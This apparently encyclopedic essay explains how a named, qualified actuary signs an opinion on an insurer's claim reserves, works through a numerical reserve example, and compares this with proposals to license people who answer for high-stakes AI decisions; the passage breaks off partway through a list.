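# Actuarial sign-off as a model for accountable AI decisions

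## What an actuary signs, and why the law asks for a name

In actuarial sign-off, a named, qualified actuary signs a statement, called an actuarial opinion, about the money an insurer has set aside to pay claims. The opinion usually concludes that the amount is reasonable. Many countries require one by law, and an actuary who signs a careless one can face professional discipline or lose the right to practise. Actuarial sign-off is now also a candidate model for deciding who should answer for high-stakes decisions made by AI systems.

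An actuary is a professional trained to evaluate the financial implications of uncertain future events, often with statistical models, according to a draft glossary from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2019), which sets standards for insurance regulators around the world. Actuaries help insurers set premiums and work out how much capital they need. They also estimate what an insurer owes on unpaid claims, and the signed opinion covers that estimate.

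### Reserves, and why outsiders struggle to check them

A manufacturer knows fairly soon what it cost to make the goods it sold last year, but an insurer may not know the cost of the policies it sold. An insurer sells a promise to pay if something goes wrong, and *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a text for student actuaries, explains that the final cost of some events takes years, possibly decades, to become known. A claim for a burst pipe is settled quickly, but an injury may take twenty years to appear and then lead to a court case.

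The insurer still has to publish accounts every year, so it records an estimate of the claims it has yet to pay. This estimate is called the reserve, or "technical provisions" in many countries. It covers events that have already happened, including those nobody has reported yet. As early as the 1960s, New York law required insurers to hold enough for claims "whether reported or unreported".

Surplus is an insurer's assets minus its liabilities, and it absorbs the error if the reserve proves too small. For example, an insurer with $500 million in assets, a $300 million reserve and $100 million in other debts has a surplus of $100 million. If the claims eventually cost $360 million, 20% more than the reserve, the insurer loses 60% of its surplus. If they cost more than $400 million, it cannot pay everyone. Until the claims come in, though, its accounts still show a surplus of $100 million.

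A low reserve can also lead to a larger shortfall. Friedland describes how managers who believe the low figure conclude that past policies were cheap to provide, cut prices, and attract customers whose premiums will not cover their claims either. Too high a reserve does damage too, since it can push an insurer to raise prices and lose business it should have kept.

Customers are badly placed to catch any of this. Plantin and Rochet, in *When Insurers Go Bust*, compare policyholders to a company's bankers because they provide its money, but note that they are too scattered to monitor it as a bank monitors a large borrower. The two economists conclude that it may be efficient to give the monitoring to a public authority. But that authority works largely from financial statements that the insurer prepares. Friedland warns that if a low reserve makes the insurer look healthier in those statements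 than it is, the regulator may step in too late to restore the company's strength.

The cause of the error is also unclear when it finally appears. Court awards may have risen in a way nobody could have foreseen, or somebody may have picked a convenient assumption, and the size of the shortfall does not show which. A rule that punished every reserve that proved too low would therefore often punish bad luck, and the signed opinion concerns whether the estimate was reasonable when the actuary made it.

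### How a named person entered the law

Actuaries have had a role in British regulation since 1819, according to Daykin in *The Regulatory Role of the Actuary*, but the modern version dates from 1974, when the UK introduced the Appointed Actuary system for life insurers. Other countries built their own versions. *The Appointed Actuary* (1987), a paper published by the British profession, describes government supervision as only part of the system. The professional bodies supplied the rest, much of it through custom that had not been fully written down, so the state in effect relied on the profession to discipline its own members.

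The requirement in the United States grew out of the mid-1970s insolvencies of a number of property and casualty insurers (which cover things like cars, buildings and legal liability), many of which had inadequate reserves. Friedland recounts that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators agree common rules, then recommended that insurers file an opinion on their reserves with their annual accounts. A few states made this compulsory in 1980, and in 1990 the NAIC began requiring it of most such insurers. Since 1993 the signer has been called the appointed actuary, because the NAIC required the insurer's board to make the appointment. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Loss Reserve Law Manual* (2025) tracks the requirements in the fifty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

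*Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in actuarial work, compares the law in the European Union, Switzerland, the United States and Ghana. It finds three elements in all four: a named natural person, a defined object of opinion, and a sanction on that person.

A natural person is a human being, not a company. Under the NAIC (2025) definitions, the insurer's board appoints a "Qualified Actuary", though a state's insurance commissioner can approve somebody else. The actuary may work for the insurer or a consulting firm, but the appointment belongs to the individual either way.

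An American appointed actuary gives an opinion on a narrow question, whether the reserve that the insurer has recorded is reasonable. The opinion does not guarantee that the money will suffice or cover whether the company is well run. Opinions in other countries differ somewhat. When Friedland wrote, Australian actuaries had to state what amount they would themselves consider adequate, and a Slovenian certified actuary could give a favourable opinion, an unfavourable one or one with a reservation, with reasons. In each case, somebody can later check whether the actuary's statement followed from the work behind it.

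The sanction can be professional discipline, legal liability or, in most jurisdictions, the loss of the licence to practise. *Who Signs the Opinion?* puts the most emphasis on these sanctions. A badly priced policy shows up within about a year, but a shortfall in reserves can grow unnoticed for ten, so customers and investors cannot be counted on to punish the insurer in time, and professional discipline has to take their place.

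The paper's claim that the law in all these systems names a person and not a process is too strong. The EU's insurance directive, Solvency II, requires an "actuarial function", which can be a team. The Irish text, as given in Better Regulation's *Regulation 50 Actuarial function* (2016), requires that function to tell the board how reliable and adequate the calculation is. Under the international principles in the IAIS's *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool*, every insurer should likewise have an effective actuarial function, and "some jurisdictions" may require an appointed actuary. A named signer is therefore a common addition to the function, but a country can leave it out.

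### The problem of many hands

Many people contribute to a reserve before it appears in the accounts. A claims handler estimates what one injured driver will receive. Somebody extracts the payment records. An analyst chooses a method and decides how much weight to give an unusual year, a manager argues for a lower figure, the finance director picks the number, and the board approves it. If the reserve turns out to be half of what the insurer needed, each of them can blame somebody else, and may be right to.

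In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thought the usual remedies, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person's own conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

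Mark Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, a scholar of public administration, sorts the available remedies into four and finds a cost in each:

- Holding the organisation to account as a single body spares outsiders the work of finding out who did what. But the penalty may fall on innocent staff, or come too late to change anything.
- Calling the person at the top is simple, and outsiders know at once whom to call. That person often hears of trouble late and in fragments.
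- Treating every member as answerable for the whole is quick, and unfair, since it makes no distinction between a director who ordered the wrongdoing and a statistician who processed the data.
- Judging each person on their own contribution is the fairest course. It assumes, however, that people inside a hierarchy had real room to act differently.

Organisations also outlast the people who shape them, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Bovens writes that their conduct is often a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

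Thompson (2014) returned to the problem of many hands in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. He granted that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, one can blame every individual as far as the facts allow and still find that the harm exceeds their combined fault. He still opposed punishing only the organisation, partly because individuals end up bearing many of the consequences anyway, whatever their share of the fault. He proposed designating particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's design. If they neglect that duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people caused the failure. He noted the irony that this solution involves even more people.

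The appointed actuary is an older role much like that of Thompson's overseers, though the fit is imperfect. The overseers watch how an organisation works and change it or recommend changes, while the actuary judges one figure and may have little say over how the insurer prices or sells. In both cases, a named person has the duty before anything goes wrong. If the reserve later falls short, it is easier to ask whether the signer had good grounds for calling it reasonable than to establish who among forty people caused the shortfall.

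### Who else is involved

The actuary's signature does not relieve the other parties of their own duties. The insurer's management runs the business and records the reserve. The board appoints the actuary, receives reports on whether the reserve is adequate, and under the IAIS principles remains responsible even for work the insurer outsources. An external auditor examines the annual accounts as a whole. Under IAIS guidance, auditors should report signs of material fraud or regulatory breaches to the regulator without delay and without first asking the insurer's permission.

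The regulator, which the IAIS calls the supervisor, licenses and inspects insurers and decides what to do when an opinion is worrying. It can also check the work supporting an opinion. The Washington State Legislature's statute *Statement of actuarial opinion* (2006) requires property and casualty insurers to submit a signed opinion every year. If the supporting report is missing or unacceptable, the state commissioner may hire a second actuary at the insurer's expense.

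According to the IAIS, an insurer that replaces its appointed actuary should notify the regulator and give reasons. In some countries, the insurer and the actuary must also state whether they disagreed over the actuary's opinion. These disclosures make it harder for an insurer to quietly replace an actuary with a more agreeable one. The regulator should also be able to require a replacement when an actuary performs badly or has a conflict of interest.

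Professional bodies decide who is fit to sign and what happens to members who do it badly. The American Academy of Actuaries says an American signer must have passed the relevant examinations or shown an equivalent education, have suitable experience, and keep up continuing education. The signer must also belong to an association that enforces a code of conduct and takes part in the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which deals with complaints against actuaries. A separate body, the Actuarial Standards Board, writes the rules on how to do the work. Canada has combined these jobs. Friedland describes appointed actuaries there following standards set by their own professional institute.

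### Responsible, answerable, liable

People use "responsible", "answerable" and "liable" almost interchangeably, and the confusion does harm in arguments about accountability. A person is responsible for a task if it is their job. "Responsible" can also mean having contributed to an outcome, which is the sense Thompson uses in his later paper. A person is answerable if they have to explain themselves to somebody who is entitled to question and judge them. Bovens breaks this into stages. The person gives an account, the other party questions it, and then comes a judgment, sometimes with a sanction. A person is liable, in the sense that matters here, if they have to pay for the harm.

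Responsibility, answerability and liability for a bad reserve can fall on different parties. The analyst who chose the wrong method was responsible for that task, but may never have to explain it to anyone outside the company. The appointed actuary is answerable for the opinion, even if others did most of the arithmetic. The insurer is liable for the claims and has to find the money to pay them.

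An actuary's personal liability for a signed opinion can be small. Under the Washington statute, an appointed actuary is liable for damages over the opinion only to the insurer and the commissioner, except in cases of fraud or willful misconduct. A family whose claim goes unpaid after an honest but careless opinion cannot recover its loss from the actuary. In Washington, at least, the public has to rely on discipline, the regulator, and whatever care actuaries take because the insurer could sue them.

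AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) upset this division of labour, because they can do the work but cannot answer for it or pay for mistakes. One view is that a licensed person should sign for an AI system's high-stakes decisions and be personally accountable for them. Another is that the firm using the system should be accountable, through its board and senior executives. A third is that a signature on AI work becomes a formality, because the signer ends up approving work they have not really checked.

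## How a reserve opinion is made and signed

Most property and casualty insurers in the United States must attach a signed actuarial opinion to the annual accounts they file with state regulators. The accounts show the insurer's financial position on 31 December and are due by 1 March. The opinion, formally called a Statement of Actuarial Opinion, has a fixed form. The steps below follow one for an invented insurer, from the board's choice of an actuary to the regulator's reading of the opinion. Figures are in millions of dollars.

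### The rules behind the form

The NAIC, an association of regulators, writes the instructions for the opinion. It cannot make law, but states give its instructions legal force by referring to them. Washington and California both require insurers to follow the NAIC's text when they file (Washington State Legislature; Counsel Stack). The newest revision, in the NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025), applies to accounts for the year ending 31 December 2026. Regulators adopted it in March 2026, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars' bulletin *March 2026 NAIC Related Activity* (2026).

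The instructions settle what the insurer must file. The actuary's methods come under the profession's own rules, the Actuarial Standards of Practice, and these three matter most for a reserve opinion:

- Standard No. 43, which dates from 2007, covers the estimate of unpaid claims. The actuary should consider several methods, or explain why one is enough.
- Standard No. 36 covers which opinions an actuary can give about a reserve and when a warning is due. The current version is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024).
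- Standard No. 41 covers communication. A report has to be clear enough for another qualified actuary to judge the work. It also has to identify who is responsible for each important assumption, and an actuary who leaves that out takes on the responsibility.

The standards bind members of the main American actuarial bodies. An actuary can depart from a standard but has to disclose any material departure, and the law prevails where it conflicts with a standard. The American Academy of Actuaries also publishes practice notes, which describe current practice and offer sample wording but are not binding. The latest, *Statements of Actuarial Opinion on P/C Loss Reserves* (2025), came out on December 31.

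### Appointing the actuary

The board of directors, or one of its committees, must appoint the actuary by 31 December of the year the opinion covers. Under the NAIC's *2025 P&C Statement of Actuarial Opinion Instructions* (2024), the actuary gives the board a short biography and an account of how they meet the qualification rules, and the board records that it reviewed both. The insurer then has five business days to tell its home state's insurance commissioner who the actuary is, who appointed them and when.

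Besides passing examinations, a signer needs at least three years of relevant experience under the review of someone already qualified to sign, according to the July 2026 draft of the NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion*. Every year the signer must complete 15 hours of relevant continuing education, at least six of them involving contact with outside actuaries or other professionals.

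The NAIC also checks the course materials for the examinations. In 2024 and 2025, experts compared the two American actuarial societies' materials with the NAIC's list of what a signer must know. The review led to requests for changes, and regulators then decided which qualifications to accept.

Signers must also disclose whether they are employees of the insurer or outside consultants. Insurers with less than $1 million in premiums and less than $1 million in reserves can file a sworn statement of those amounts instead of an opinion. An insurer can also claim a hardship exemption if the opinion would cost more than 1% of its surplus or 3% of its premiums, whichever is lower. The example insurer has a surplus of $60 million, so its 1% limit is $600,000.

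### From payment records to an estimate

The actuary begins by listing the amounts that the opinion covers, mainly unpaid claims and the cost of handling them, both before and after reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy to cover part of their own claims). The list excludes premiums that the insurer has collected but not yet earned on ordinary one-year policies. Standard No. 36 also does not require the actuary to judge whether the insurer has enough assets to back the reserve.

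Suppose the insurer began business three years ago. The table shows the total the insurer had paid on each year's claims after one, two and three years.

| Year of the claims | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 165 | |
| Year 3 | 120 | | |

A common way to fill in the blanks is the development method, which assumes that payments on recent claims will grow in the same proportions as payments on older ones. For years 1 and 2 together, the insurer had paid 210 after one year and 315 after two, so payments grew by a factor of 315 ÷ 210 = 1.5. Only year 1 has reached its third year, and its payments grew by a further factor of 165 ÷ 150 = 1.1. If year 1 is now fully paid, the rest follows:

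- Year 2 claims will cost 165 × 1.1 = 181.5. The insurer has paid 165, which leaves 16.5.
- Year 3 claims will cost 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198. The insurer has paid 120, which leaves 78.

The estimate of unpaid claims is therefore 16.5 + 78 = 94.5.

This result depends on payment records, which somebody else usually prepares. The actuary names that person in the opinion and states that the data looked reasonable and consistent. The actuary also confirms that the data agrees with Schedule P, the part of the annual accounts that sets out claims by year and type of insurance. The 2026 instructions make this last check stricter by requiring the actuary to compare Schedule P with the data used in the analysis, because even if the insurer's file matches the accounts, claims could drop out in the actuary's own spreadsheets. The NAIC wants actuaries to show that data was "neither created nor destroyed"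 along the way.

Auditors also test Schedule P, but generally only the payments from the latest calendar year. In the example, those are 15 on year 1 claims, 55 on year 2 and 120 on year 3, for a total of 190. The development method relies on older payments as well. If the first figure in the table should have been 105 instead of 100, correcting it would lower the first factor to about 1.47 and the estimate to 89.9. An audit of the latest year's payments would not catch the mistake.

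The choice of method can move the estimate by a similar amount. Suppose the insurer collected 270 in premiums in year 3 and had set its prices expecting to pay out 70% of premiums in claims. Year 3 claims would then cost 189, leaving 69 still to pay, or 85.5 for both years together. This method ignores what the insurer has paid so far on year 3 claims, so a few unusual early payments cannot distort the estimate, but it can also be too low in a bad year. Regulators expect the actuary to explain such choices. Under the NAIC guidance, the phrase "actuarial judgment" is not enough of an explanation, and past ratios of claims to premiums have little value if the insurer has since changed its prices a lot.

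Sometimes the actuary relies on an analysis by someone not under their direction, such as a specialist who models asbestos claims. If the analysis supports a material part of the reserve, the actuary must name that person and their employer in the opinion. Standard No. 36 allows this reliance only where the actuary judges it reasonable, given factors such as the amount involved and the other person's expertise. From 2026 the actuary must also disclose, in a separate report, how much of the reserve depends on the other person's work and whether the actuary reviewed its methods, assumptions and arithmetic. An actuary who did not review them can still sign if the report discloses this. The rules are written for reliance on a person with a name and an employer, and an AI system does not fit that description.

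### Five possible opinions

The insurer's management decides what reserve to record, and in the example it has chosen 85. That is 9.5 below the actuary's estimate, but the actuary does not have to object. Under Standard No. 36, a reserve is reasonable if it lies between the lowest and highest estimates the actuary would accept.

The range in this example comes from the first development factor. It was exactly 1.5 for both year 1 and year 2, but two years is little evidence, so the actuary decides that anything from 1.4 to 1.6 would be defensible. With a factor of 1.4, year 3 claims cost 184.8 and total unpaid claims are 81.3. With 1.6, year 3 claims cost 211.2 and the total is 107.7. Since 85 lies between 81.3 and 107.7, the actuary can call it reasonable.

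There are five types of opinion, and the actuary must state which one applies.

| Type of opinion | When the actuary gives it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The reserve is within the actuary's range | A reserve from 81.3 to 107.7 |
| Inadequate | The reserve is below the lowest amount the actuary considers reasonable, which the actuary must disclose | A reserve below 81.3 |
| Excessive | The reserve is above the highest amount the actuary considers reasonable, which the actuary must disclose | A reserve above 107.7 |
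| Qualified | The actuary cannot judge one or more important items but can judge the rest | The insurer also has pollution claims that nobody can reasonably estimate |
| No opinion | The data or analysis is too poor to support a conclusion | The payment records for years 1 and 2 are missing |

In a favourable opinion, the actuary states that the reserve meets the state's insurance laws, follows accepted actuarial standards and makes a reasonable provision for unpaid claims. The first two statements are rarely an issue, according to *How (and Why) to Read a Statement of Actuarial Opinion*, a guide by the consultancy Huggins Actuarial.

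The NAIC's *Reserving Risk Assessment*, a handbook chapter for analysts who review insurers' filings, states that nearly all opinions conclude that the reserve is reasonable and that analysts should flag any other type of opinion for immediate attention. Management therefore has a strong motive to keep the reserve within the actuary's range of reasonable estimates, but much less reason to care where in that range it falls.

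### What "reasonable" leaves to management

Management's choice within the range greatly affects how healthy the insurer looks. With a reserve of 85, surplus is 60. Ignoring tax, surplus would be 50.5 if management recorded the actuary's estimate of 94.5, 37.3 with a reserve at the top of the range, and 63.7 with one at the bottom. The actuary could call the reserve reasonable in all four cases.

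The opinion also depends on how wide a range the actuary is prepared to defend. If the actuary thought only factors from 1.45 to 1.55 were reasonable, the range would run from 87.9 to 101.1, and 85 would be inadequate. Two years of claims records cannot show whether the narrower or wider range is right, so a second actuary with the same data could reach the opposite opinion without making a mistake.

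The range covers reasonable estimates, but actual claims can fall outside it. The second development factor, 1.1, is based on a single year. If it turned out to be 1.15 and the first factor stayed at 1.5, unpaid claims would come to 111.8, above the top of the range, and even a reserve of 107.7 would be too low.

This freedom is justified because nobody knows the right figure, and a rule that imposed one estimate would give it more authority than it deserves. But an insurer can choose the low end every year and still receive a clean opinion each time. American regulators leave the discretion in place and require further disclosures that make its use easier to see. The most important is a warning about what could happen if the reserve proves too low.

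### When a warning is due

The actuary must state whether there are significant risks that could result in "material adverse deviation", meaning that claims could exceed the reserve by an amount that matters. In 2010 the NAIC required a comment only if the actuary thought the risk was significant. Now every actuary has to answer yes or no.

To decide whether to give the warning, the actuary first sets a materiality standard, the amount above which a shortfall would be important, and explains why they chose it. In the example the standard is 20% of surplus, or 12. Under Standard No. 36, the actuary should give the warning if the reserve plus the materiality standard is within the range of reasonable estimates. Here 85 + 12 = 97, which is well below the top of the range, 107.7. The range therefore includes estimates under which the insurer loses more than a fifth of its surplus, so the actuary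 should give the warning.

The reserve is still reasonable, so the actuary can give it both a favourable opinion and a warning. The warning does not mean that the actuary expects a loss.

The rule also requires a warning for less aggressive reserves. If management had recorded the actuary's own estimate of 94.5, adding 12 would give 106.5, which is still within the range. The rule would stop requiring a warning only if management recorded more than 95.7. Even then, the actuary could give one, because Standard No. 36 allows a warning when the sum is above the range.

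The actuary can also avoid the warning by choosing a materiality standard above 22.7, or 38% of surplus. But the actuary has to disclose the standard in dollars in the same exhibit as the insurer's surplus, so a regulator would see at once that it was unusually high. The NAIC handbook suggests that analysts contact the insurer if the standard is large relative to surplus.

The example uses a percentage of surplus, but the actuary could have chosen a percentage of the reserve, or the size of loss that would take the insurer below a regulatory capital threshold. The threshold is especially relevant for weak insurers. American regulators compare the capital an insurer has with the capital it needs for its risks. A ratio of about 200% is the Company Action Level, below which the insurer has to explain to its regulator how it will recover. The handbook compares an insurer at 205% with one at 600%.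 A small increase in reserves could push the weaker insurer below that level, so its actuary might choose a lower standard even if the two have similar business.

Regulators run a separate check called the Bright Line Indicator. It compares 10% of the insurer's reserve with the gap between its capital and the Company Action Level. In the example, 10% of the reserve is 8.5. If the insurer's capital is 60 and the Company Action Level is 52, the gap is only 8, which triggers the check. An actuary who gave no warning in that situation should expect to explain why.

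An actuary who wants to please management could widen the range in both directions to make a low reserve easier to call reasonable, but that would also make the warning harder to avoid. Extending only the lower end would need its own justification, which a regulator could ask to see.

The actuary must also describe the main company-specific risks behind the conclusion. Regulators want to hear about risks such as a recent move into a new line of business, and a remark that juries may become more generous is not enough. The NAIC working group behind the guidance considers these comments the most valuable part of the opinion, because nearly every opinion reaches the same conclusion.

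### What the board and the regulator see

The public can read the opinion, but not two further documents that the actuary prepares. The first is the Actuarial Opinion Summary, which most insurers in states that require it must send to their home regulator by 15 March. It compares the reserve with the actuary's own figures. For the example insurer, the summary would contain:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
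| Actuary's range | 81.3 to 107.7 |
| Actuary's estimate | 94.5 |
| Reserve recorded by management | 85 |
| Difference between reserve and estimate | −9.5 |

A policyholder who reads the opinion would learn that the actuary considers the reserve reasonable, treats 12 as a material amount and sees a significant risk of a shortfall larger than that. Only the regulator would learn that management had recorded 9.5 less than the actuary's estimate. The NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026), a draft checklist for analysts, directs them to assess how much such a difference matters. Here the difference is 16% of surplus and 11% of the reserve, and is below the materiality standard of 12.

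The summary also helps regulators spot an insurer whose reserves keep proving too low. If adverse development was more than 5% of the previous year's surplus in at least three of the past five years, the actuary must identify the claims or management decisions mainly responsible. With a surplus of 60, the limit would be 3 a year. Because the test covers several years, it can reveal a pattern that a single "reasonable" opinion would not show. But a new insurer like the one in the example has too little history to fail the test, and one that has just begun to record low reserves will pass for the first two bad years.

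Not every state has adopted the NAIC's model law on the summary. The Texas Administrative Code gives the purpose as helping the state identify insurers that need more analysis.

The second confidential document, the Actuarial Report, contains the full analysis, from the payment records to the conclusion, in enough detail for another actuary to evaluate it. The insurer must have it ready by 1 May, or within two weeks of a request from a state commissioner, and must keep it for seven years. The NAIC guidance envisages that regulators will be able to use the report instead of making their own estimates. This saves regulators effort, but it also means that their check often starts from the signer's own work.

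If something worries them, analysts can also question the insurer or the actuary, request the report, meet management, or recommend an independent actuary or a targeted examination of the insurer.

The actuary must also report to the insurer's board every year. The balance sheet allows only one figure for the reserve, and the NAIC working group wants directors to understand how uncertain that figure is. They should hear whether the actuary has given a warning, where the risk comes from and what amount counts as material. The working group strongly encourages actuaries to present in person but allows a written report, and the board's minutes must record how the actuary reported.

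### Errors and departures

Under the NAIC instructions, a reserve opinion is in error only if the actuary relied on facts that were incorrect on the date of the accounts, and correct facts would have led to a materially different opinion or no opinion. An opinion is not in error just because claims turn out to cost more than the reserve.

Suppose the insurer had left 10 of payments out of its records for year 3, so that it had paid 130. With a factor of 1.4, the bottom of the range for unpaid claims would then be 86.7 instead of 81.3. That is above the reserve of 85, so the actuary should have called the reserve inadequate, and the opinion is in error. If the records were right and claims later cost 105 because of an unexpected court ruling, the opinion would stand.

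An actuary who discovers such an error before the end of the year must notify the board or its audit committee in writing within five business days. If the actuary cannot yet tell whether the opinion needs to change, the insurer has ten business days to provide corrected data and any other support the actuary needs. If the insurer does not, the actuary notifies both the board and the state commissioner. The insurer must also send the commissioner any amended opinion and give the actuary proof that it did. If the proof does not arrive within five business days, the actuary must tell the commissioner. These steps make it hard for an insurer to hide a correction, and the instructions protect actuaries from liability for what they report in good faith.

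When a board replaces its actuary, the instructions require four steps:

1. The insurer tells its home state's insurance department within five business days.
2. Within another ten business days, it sends the commissioner a letter describing any disagreements with the former actuary in the previous 24 months, such as over the warning, the quality of the data or the type of opinion. It has to include disagreements that they resolved.
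3. In the same period, the insurer asks the former actuary to state whether the letter is accurate.
4. The former actuary replies within ten business days, giving reasons for any disagreement, and the insurer sends that reply to the commissioner.

The former actuary can therefore tell the regulator if they disagree with the insurer's account. The process does not stop the insurer from replacing the actuary, and an actuary who wants to keep the job may still give way. It also may not reveal quiet pressure on the actuary. According to the NAIC guidance, regulators do not expect to hear about routine discussions while the actuary is drafting. If a manager persuades the actuary at that stage to lower the bottom of the range from 87.9 to 81.3, both may regard it as an ordinary comment on a draft.

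### Other opinions, other questions

Other countries, and other parts of American finance, also require an actuary's signature, but they differ in what the actuary has to judge.

| System | Who is named | What the actuary signs | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US property and casualty insurers | Appointed actuary | An opinion on whether the reserve is reasonable | The board, state regulators and the public |
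| US life insurers | Appointed actuary | An opinion on whether the assets behind the reserves are adequate to meet future obligations | State regulators |
| US pension plans | Enrolled actuary | A certified statement of the plan's funding | Federal agencies |
| Canada | Appointed actuary | A valuation of the insurer's liabilities to policyholders | The board, the federal regulator and readers of the accounts |
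| Australia | Appointed actuary | Advice on the insurer's liabilities and a report on its financial condition | The board and the national regulator |
| Switzerland | Responsible actuary | A report on matters including whether the insurer's provisions are sufficient | The insurer's management and the national regulator |

An American life insurer may hold investments for decades before it pays a claim, so a reasonable reserve is not enough if the investments behind it will not produce cash in time. The insurer's actuary carries out an asset adequacy analysis, which typically compares cash from the investments with payments to policyholders under different conditions, such as a long fall in interest rates. The NAIC handbook for life insurers describes a favourable opinion as giving analysts "significant comfort" that the insurer will meet its obligations. As in property and casualty insurance,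 the actuary supports the signed opinion with documents. The Alabama Administrative Code's *Actuarial Opinion and Memorandum* provides for a memorandum on the analysis and a summary of the issues for the regulator.

A federal board licenses the actuaries who certify American pension funding, and it can suspend them or end their enrolment. The plan's administrator engages the actuary on behalf of the people in the plan. An insurer's appointed actuary has no such client, because the insurer's board makes the appointment.

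In Canada the appointed actuary values the liabilities, whereas an American appointed actuary judges a figure that management has chosen. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *2025 Guidance to the Appointed Actuary and Valuation Actuaries* (2025) therefore covers how to do that valuation. Canadian management has less freedom than American management to record a reserve of 85 when the actuary's valuation is 94.5.

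Australia reduces the discretion in another way. Its capital rules generally set the target reserve for general insurers, the rough equivalent of American property and casualty companies, at a level with a 75% chance of being sufficient. The actuary still has to estimate how uncertain the claims are. In Switzerland, the responsible actuary has a broader duty to check the insurer's position and must promptly tell management about any shortcomings. The UK, where the appointed actuary's modern role began, now regulates an insurer's chief actuary as a senior manager.

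### The working parts

The signature is the visible part of a larger arrangement. Its parts can be listed separately, and the American property and casualty opinion is stronger on some than on others:

- Named person. One individual signs, with a date and contact details, whoever else contributed.
- Narrow question. The opinion covers listed amounts on a single date, so another actuary can check it.
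- Written standard. Another actuary can apply the same test for a reasonable reserve and the same rule for a warning. They may still disagree about the range, so the standard constrains judgement without replacing it.
- Qualification. The rule that signers must first work under somebody already qualified depends on a supply of junior work from which to learn.
- Access to data. The actuary can trace the figures back to the accounts, and can decline to give an opinion if the data is too poor.
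- Independence. This is a weak point. The insurer pays the actuary, may employ them and can replace them. Appointment by the board and an annual report to it give the actuary a route around management, but not around the company.
- A regulator who reads the result. State analysts see the actuary's own estimate next to management's figure and can ask for the full analysis. Without a reader who can act on it, a warning would change little.
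- Protected exit. A dismissed actuary can tell the regulator about a disagreement, although the rules do not save the actuary's job.
- Sanction. An actuary whose professional body expels them can also lose the right to sign next year's opinion, for any insurer.

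## The case for a licensed person who answers for an AI's decisions

Supporters of licensing want high-stakes AI to have something like an appointed actuary. Before an organisation could use an AI system to diagnose patients or refuse loans, a qualified person would have to approve it, and that person could lose the right to practise for approving it carelessly. Some proposals would license the engineers who build AI, others would license the auditors who inspect it, and others would extend the duties of existing professions.

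Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to decide which emergency patients can safely go home. The developer chose the training data, a contractor ran the tests, hospital staff connected the system to patient records, and a manager decided how cautious it should be. If the system sends home a patient who then dies, investigators face the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible when many contributed. Under a licensing law, the hospital could not switch the system on until a licensed person had signed a statement that it was safe for the hospital's patients.

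The signer would then have a reason to ask questions that nobody was previously responsible for asking, such as whether the contractor had tested the system on people over eighty. If it hadn't, the signer could refuse to sign, and the hospital would have to run the tests or go without the system. If a patient died after the signer approved the system, the regulator would know whom to question and could compare the signed statement with the tests behind it.

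### The engineer's seal

Sharma (2025), a law professor who wants the United States to license AI engineers, bases the rule for signers on a construction disaster. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the design that a colleague was managing, assuming the colleague would catch any mistake. The engineer later argued that each person was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and found that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

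Under Sharma's version of sign-off for AI, whoever gives final approval would answer for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave before release). The signer would also be responsible for any gap between two people's jobs.

The engineer's rule is stricter than the American reliance rules for appointed actuaries, who don't have to review every analysis behind their opinion. It leaves fewer gaps in accountability, but it requires a signer who can judge every part of the work.

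### What a licence adds

A company could ask someone to approve its AI systems without any new law, but it could also overrule or dismiss that person. A licence changes this because the employer does not issue it and cannot restore it if it is lost. Sharma compares the engineer to a doctor, whom a hospital cannot order to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean careless treatment. In an earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) answered the objection that executives, not engineers, decide what to build. Sharma argued that hospital boards set budgets too, but clinical practice limits what they can demand, and licensed engineers could limit their employers in the same way.

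Licensing would also set a minimum level of skill. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease, some within four weeks. Sharma cites researchers who found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and who judged none of them ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using them. Errors that basic would count as malpractice in a licensed profession.

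Courts would also judge licensed engineers differently. A jury can disregard industry custom in an ordinary negligence case, but in a malpractice case it has to respect accepted professional practice, which expert witnesses describe. An engineer who followed that practice would therefore have a defence even if the system went wrong.

Sharma's plan would expose engineers to more lawsuits than appointed actuaries face in Washington State, however, because victims of careless engineering could sue the engineer. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. That would give victims a source of compensation and managers a financial reason not to press for shortcuts.

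### The AI Architect

NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur proposed a new profession created by law, with the working title of AI Architect, in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023). The law would require an architect to sign off certain AI systems, but most programmers would not need the qualification.

An architect would also be the only person entitled to explain how a model works to the people it affects. Explainable AI techniques can show, for example, which facts about a borrower counted most against a loan. But someone still has to interpret the result, and may have a reason to distort it. A company might alter an explanation to protect its intellectual property, or a bank employee might do so to refuse loans for improper reasons. The architect would sign the explanation and answer personally for its accuracy.

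The profession would have these main features:

- Protected title. Only people on an official register could call themselves AI Architects. A title is not enough by itself. Every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work in its own way, and the national engineering body has found this troublesome because the work overlaps with ordinary software development.
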